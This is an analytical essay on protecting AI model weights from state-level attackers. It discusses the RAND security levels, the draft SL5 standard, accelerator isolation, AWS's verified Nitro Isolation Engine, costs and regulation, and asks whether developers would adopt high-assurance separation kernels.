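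A developer keeps model weights in storage and loads them into accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations. A host processor, normally running Linux, sends the accelerators their work. An attacker who takes over Linux can usually read whatever Linux can read, including weights on their way to the chips. Would a developer run the machines that store or serve its weights on a high-assurance separation kernel to prevent this? Here, "high-assurance" means that there is strong evidence the kernel's isolation works, such as a public certificate, a machine-checked proof or a private evaluation.

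### RAND's five levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for AI model weights in a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop. Lisa Thiergart, the lead author of a draft standard for the top level, summarises them in the talk *Security*. A system at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and one at SL5 a state that has made stealing the weights a priority.

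The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes that last attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can afford to find or buy an unknown flaw in Linux, so a host that relies on all of Linux for its security is a weak point.

The same attacker can also bribe employees, tamper with hardware or break into the building. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of the RAND report that its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 attack vectors. A separation kernel helps only against those that go through the host's software.

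*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic post, reports that RAND considered robust protection against state attackers "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

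Thiergart and colleagues put all the sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the machines that handle weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", which run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. At a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days to get out, even if nobody noticed. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

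The standard also calls for accelerators that protect the weights when an attacker already controls the host. The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from part of the accelerator's memory, decrypts the weights there and does the calculation. It encrypts anything that has to leave before it restores the host's access. A separation kernel would make the host more trustworthy, whereas this design tries to protect the weights without trusting the host. None of the key interventions in the standard's overview is a separation kernel.

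The host can still do damage because it chooses what the accelerator does next. Suppose the developer has signed two necessary operations, one that copies numbers between areas of memory and one that sends the contents of an output area to a user. A compromised host could use the first to copy weights into the output area and the second to send them to an accomplice, disguised as an ordinary answer. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest that the accelerator's firmware could check the order of operations. Alternatively, the developer could merge operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak weights, alone or in combination.

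Commercial chips have other gaps. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area of the host processor, and vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks. A developer that wants stronger protection has to ask for it before the vendor finishes designing the chip.

If vendors did supply such chips, the most important evidence would concern the accelerator's firmware, which enforces all the other protections. Under the standard, developers test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example to confirm that the host can't read isolated memory. Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies here too, since tests can miss a flaw.

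### What companies have deployed

Amazon Web Services now runs a formally verified isolation kernel, the Nitro Isolation Engine, on ordinary commercial servers. This small program sits beneath the company's hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor must request changes through a small set of calls and can't read customers' data directly.

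AWS's engineers proved that the Nitro Isolation Engine matches its specification and that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private data unchanged. They also proved a form of non-interference, meaning that information can leave a virtual machine only through permitted flows. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan 2025) puts the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines and lists seL4 among the project's inspirations. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) announced that the engine was available on all servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own processor. The proofs assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly, and so far they cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

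AWS is a stronger exception to the claim of confinement than NIO's cars because it paid for its own proof, apparently without any regulator requiring it, whereas NIO inherited seL4's. AWS also avoided much of the hardware problem that led the NSA to give up on certified workstations by starting with one family of processors that Amazon designs itself.

But Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, and large models run mostly on accelerators. Particle News' *AWS rolls out Graviton5 CPUs and a formally verified Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the engine as a separation kernel and reports that Meta has agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton cores. If many of those are Graviton5 cores, Meta will run a lot of software on a verified kernel, though not necessarily the software that handles its model weights.

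AI companies have put more effort into confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of hardware. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic explains that even the operating system's kernel can't read the memory in this area. The hardware also disables debugging tools there and can issue an attestation, a signed statement of what code is running.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already use this approach for some AI services, and gives about a 70 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such services by mid-2027. The main selling point is users' privacy, but the post also explains that a developer can encrypt its weights so that they are readable only inside the protected area. Hardware support is also improving. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system encrypts the connections between 72 accelerators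 and 36 processors in one rack.

The developer still has to trust the chip maker and all the software inside the protected area, which may include a complete copy of Linux. Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute, want to replace that copy with seL4. In their design, AMD's hardware keeps the host out of the protected area, and seL4 reduces the trusted computing base inside it. In their abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), they promised a live demonstration on AMD processors, although they were still working on attestation.

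In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had limited outbound bandwidth and required two people to authorise certain actions, to protect model weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* includes more ambitious ideas from February 2026. One was to study whether confidential computing could cover all of its model development. Another was a pilot in which even its own researchers would use models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights.

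Anthropic chose two other projects. One was a small mock-up of its daily work under extreme security, including isolated networks, to measure how much productivity it would lose. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on many smaller security improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and run workloads in it, but had not done comparable work on physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

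The roadmap also has new goals for platform security, because Anthropic is building its own data centers and running more software on "bare-metal" machines. A company that rents a virtual machine has to accept the cloud provider's kernel, but on bare metal it can choose its own.

OpenAI has been less specific. The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI wanted accelerators to keep weights encrypted until they were loaded, and wanted AI systems to be able to run isolated from untrusted networks. In 2025 OpenAI said its own protections included "hardware-backed security" and a "zero-trust architecture", but these terms are too general to show what its hosts run. No leading AI developer seems to have announced that it keeps weights on a high-assurance separation kernel.

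### A $60 billion cluster and a 41-month evaluation

Developers can easily afford the evidence. OpenAI (2025) put its Stargate building programme at $500 billion for 10 gigawatts of capacity, or $50 billion per gigawatt. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had committed to securing that much capacity by 2029 and had already secured more by April 2026. *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank, and more* gives the planned capacity of one Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, as 1.2 gigawatts, which would cost about $60 billion at the programme's average price.

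The table compares that figure with $8.7 million, the estimated cost of certifying a kernel of seL4's size under an industry rule of thumb. In the last row, the cluster is assumed to stay in use for five years.

| Cost to the developer | Amount | Share of the cluster's price |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance for the kernel | $8.7 million | 0.015% |
| Kernel slows the cluster by 1 percent | $600 million | 1% |
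| Cluster opens one month late | $1 billion | 1.7% |

A 1 percent loss of speed would cost 69 times as much as the evidence, so a developer should worry much more about the kernel leaving accelerators idle or delaying a site's opening than about the price of a proof.

Evaluation time is a bigger problem. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell systems in quantity around the end of 2024, and TeckNexus reports that the first Vera Rubin systems are due in the second half of 2026. That is a gap of roughly 18 to 24 months. An evaluation of a Blackwell host that began in December 2024 and took as long as INTEGRITY-178B's would end in May 2028. By then the developer would probably have moved its best models to Rubin or a later system.

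The certificate would still have some use, because developers keep older accelerators running. If a developer used the Blackwell machines for five years, the certificate would cover the last 32 percent of that time. But thieves would most want the newest weights, which would usually be on hardware that evaluators had not finished examining.

Many developers also use several kinds of accelerator. elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic runs models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, each with its own security design, and that weights are only as secure as the weakest design. If each of three suppliers released a new generation every two years, the developer would have a new platform to examine every eight months on average.

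A developer that doesn't need a public certificate can avoid much of this delay. It could start using the kernel before the evidence was complete and repeat only the checks that each new chip affected. Green Hills got its kernel approved on the F-35's processor in 22 days by limiting the checks in this way, although an accelerator would change more of the system than a new PowerPC processor did.

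A developer that waited for a full evaluation might also miss the period when the architecture mattered most. The SL5 standard is mainly for companies close to automating AI research. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. A 41-month evaluation that began in December 2026 would end in May 2030.

### Drivers, serving software and speed

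A host needs an accelerator driver and serving software that divides a model among the chips and schedules users' requests. Porting these to a separation kernel would be a huge job, so a developer would probably run Linux in a partition, as Green Hills did with Windows. If the weights pass through that partition, an attacker who takes over Linux still gets them. MITRE similarly warns that seL4's ability to isolate partitions doesn't help a system that runs all its software in one partition.

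The developer could instead have one partition decrypt the weights and load them into the accelerators while Linux handled users' requests in another. But an accelerator's driver normally controls the whole device, so the driver would have to move to the first partition and become part of the TCB.

Drivers could make the evidence far more expensive. If the cost of assurance grows with the square of the code's size, as the seL4 team found for verification effort, the evidence for a driver and supporting code ten times the size of seL4 would cost about $870 million. At 100 times the size, it would cost $87 billion, more than the cluster. Verifying all of Linux would be harder still, since Heiser puts a typical monolithic kernel at about 1,000 times the size of a microkernel. AI-written proofs may already have made these figures much too high, but someone would still have to specify what a correct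 accelerator driver does, and perhaps only the vendor knows enough to do that.

An AI cluster is simpler in one respect than the office PCs that the NSA gave up on. Developers buy thousands of nearly identical machines, so evidence about one configuration could apply to a whole site.

Separation kernels also have little history on large servers. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney wrote in an abstract for the seL4 Summit that seL4's use on such machines "remains underexplored". On machines with several processor cores, seL4 normally uses a lock so that only one core can run kernel code at a time. Zhu found that the lock can add around 50 percent overhead to critical kernel operations, and proposed running a separate kernel on each core to avoid the lock.

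The effect on a whole cluster would be much smaller, because the accelerators do most of the computing. If the host spent 2 percent of its time on those operations and the accelerators had to wait for it, a 50 percent increase in that time would slow the cluster by about 1 percent, wasting $600 million of computing at Abilene. If the host could prepare the next batch of work while the accelerators were busy, the loss might be close to zero. Measuring the actual loss would require running real models on such a host.

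For a whole host, the limiting factor is therefore the software around the accelerators. A developer could easily pay for a verified kernel and do without the certificate, but the host would still run a large, changing driver with access to the weights.

### Why a developer might pay anyway

A few companies hold the most valuable model weights, and each could pay for the work on its own. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion. Spending $8.7 million on a kernel would break even if it reduced the chance of theft by 0.87 percentage points. The loss could be much higher, since a rival would gain the model and save the time needed to build one.

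AI developers also avoid the problem of buyers being unable to judge quality, because they can read the kernel's code, hire people to attack it and run the proof checker themselves. Their customers can keep their familiar software, since chatbot users never see the host's operating system. Proofs also take much less work than they used to. Two experts and a group of AI agents verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, and AI developers have better access to such agents than anyone else.

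The lack of demand that ended DEC's and Honeywell's efforts is therefore a weak reason to expect that AI developers won't adopt such architectures. AWS had most of the advantages that AI developers have, and it built a verified kernel.

The calculation is less favourable if the attacker has other ways in. If a state could bribe an employee as easily as it could break Linux, a perfect kernel might hardly change the chance of theft. Anthropic similarly says in its roadmap that security depends on the weakest link, and this is its reason for working on many small improvements.

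In 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's interface and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They took no weights. A separation kernel would not have stopped them, because their requests went through a route that Anthropic had deliberately opened.

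Some valuable secrets aren't in the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how behind a model, some of which an employee could reveal in a short conversation. Protecting the weights is less useful if a rival can get this knowledge and train its own model.

### Racing and the law

AI developers seem to be shorter of security engineers' time than of money. Anthropic could afford to build its secure mock-up but postponed it because the engineers who would have built it were needed elsewhere. This is evidence from one project at one company.

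Competition makes expensive precautions harder to justify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's roadmap from its recommendations for the industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now makes some costly protections, including one of RAND's security levels, conditional on rivals doing the same. If every leading developer waits for the others, none will adopt these protections, even if all would accept a rule that applied to everyone.

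US law does not yet require AI developers to use high-assurance separation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that include how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. Neither law prescribes a kernel, a chip or a level of evaluation, so a developer could comply by describing a security system built entirely on Linux.

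Federal rules for protecting weights were still proposals in December 2026. In its June framework for policymakers, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A duty to report theft gives developers a reason to prevent it but does not specify how.

European law may come closer to rewarding formal proofs. June Andronick of Proofcraft told the seL4 Summit that the committee drafting an operating-system standard under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act had accepted three additions on formal verification, covering correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The standard was not yet final. The Act applies to products sold in the EU, so it would probably affect companies that sell operating systems more than a developer that builds a host for its own use.

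According to another summit abstract, for a panel on certification, regulators won't require formal verification until the tools have matured and enough people are trained, investors won't pay for that without a market, and the market won't grow without a requirement. AWS adopted formal verification without a mandate because it could build the tools, train the people and deploy the result itself. Other large AI developers could do the same, but a small one probably couldn't.

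Government customers have more direct influence, since they can refuse to buy. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map their SL5 standard to Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold Secret data. A defense agency could then ask for SL5 in a contract without writing its own rules. The standard is currently voluntary, and it lets a company's own chief security officer approve the company's secure facilities. Its drafters say it is an open question whether such self-certification means much.

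### Three forms of adoption

A developer could run the whole host on a separation kernel, or only a small component that guards the weights. It could also apply the design principles to its existing software without producing high-assurance evidence.

| Form | What the kernel has to support | Effect of a new accelerator | Cost of a slow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole host | Accelerator drivers, storage, networking and serving software | New driver and often a new host processor | Accelerators may have to wait |
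| Key-release service or outbound gateway | A small program and a network driver | At most a small change to the program | Very little |
| Design principles only | No separation kernel | The developer revises its existing controls | None from a new kernel |

An AI developer is least likely to build the whole-host form itself. A cloud company is better placed to build it because the same work would serve all its customers and it sometimes designs the hardware too. If AWS extended its isolation engine to machines with accelerators, developers who rented those machines might get verified isolation by default. That would protect them from other customers and from AWS's own staff, but an attacker who broke into a developer's virtual machine could still reach the model weights there.

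A key-release service is a much better match for a separation kernel. The developer encrypts its weights and keeps the key on a separate small computer. When an accelerator needs the weights, it sends an attestation, which is a signed report of the code it is running. The service checks the signature, compares the code with an approved list and sends the key encrypted so that only that accelerator can read it. One partition could handle the network, a second could check attestations and a third could hold the key. An attacker who took over the network partition would see keys only in encrypted form.

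The service doesn't need to run Linux or be fast, and it can stay on the same hardware for ten years while the developer replaces its accelerators. Even a 41-month evaluation would leave a certificate valid for about two-thirds of that time, if the vendor kept it current. The main competition is the hardware security module, a sealed device that stores keys. Developers can already buy certified modules and may consider them good enough. Neither product helps once an approved accelerator has decrypted the weights, so the developer still has to make sure the approved code can't leak them.

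The outbound gateway would control what leaves a Weight Enclave. Simple hardware can limit the data rate by itself, and adding a kernel would only give an attacker more code to attack. A kernel would be useful if the gateway also had to inspect the data. One partition could receive results from the enclave, a second could check their format and remove anything unnecessary, and a third could send them on, much like the filter for ship positions in the naval example.

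Inspection matters most for small secrets, because at 100 kilobytes a second a terabyte of weights takes months to leak, but a one-kilobyte description of a training method takes a hundredth of a second. As with the ship positions, a filter would catch only some of these leaks.

Because the gateway is slow by design, it could run on a single core, where seL4's proofs apply, and the overhead of the multicore lock would not matter. Developers of seL4 systems already have experience with similar devices. At the summit, the Institute for Defense Analyses presented a "display diode" that lets a user work with a system in another security domain while a small trusted program controls the connection. Galois described verifying an Ethernet driver for an seL4 system already in use, although its engineers had to replace the kernel's system calls with simplified stand-ins.

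None of the technical obstacles to either component looks decisive. A developer would mainly have to decide to assign several good engineers to the work for perhaps a year, when nobody was requiring it and other security problems seemed more urgent. A government contract or a theft at a competitor could quickly make a developer willing to do so.

Developers have started to apply the design principles without the certificates. Anthropic's limits on outbound bandwidth restrict how data can leave, and its proposed pilot would have let fewer programs access raw weights. Private AI clouds remove the host's operating system from the TCB. These measures are quicker to adopt than a new kernel, and developers can improve them one at a time. But most of the evidence that they work comes from tests and the companies' own accounts, and SL5 assumes an attacker who can spend years looking for flaws the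 tests missed.
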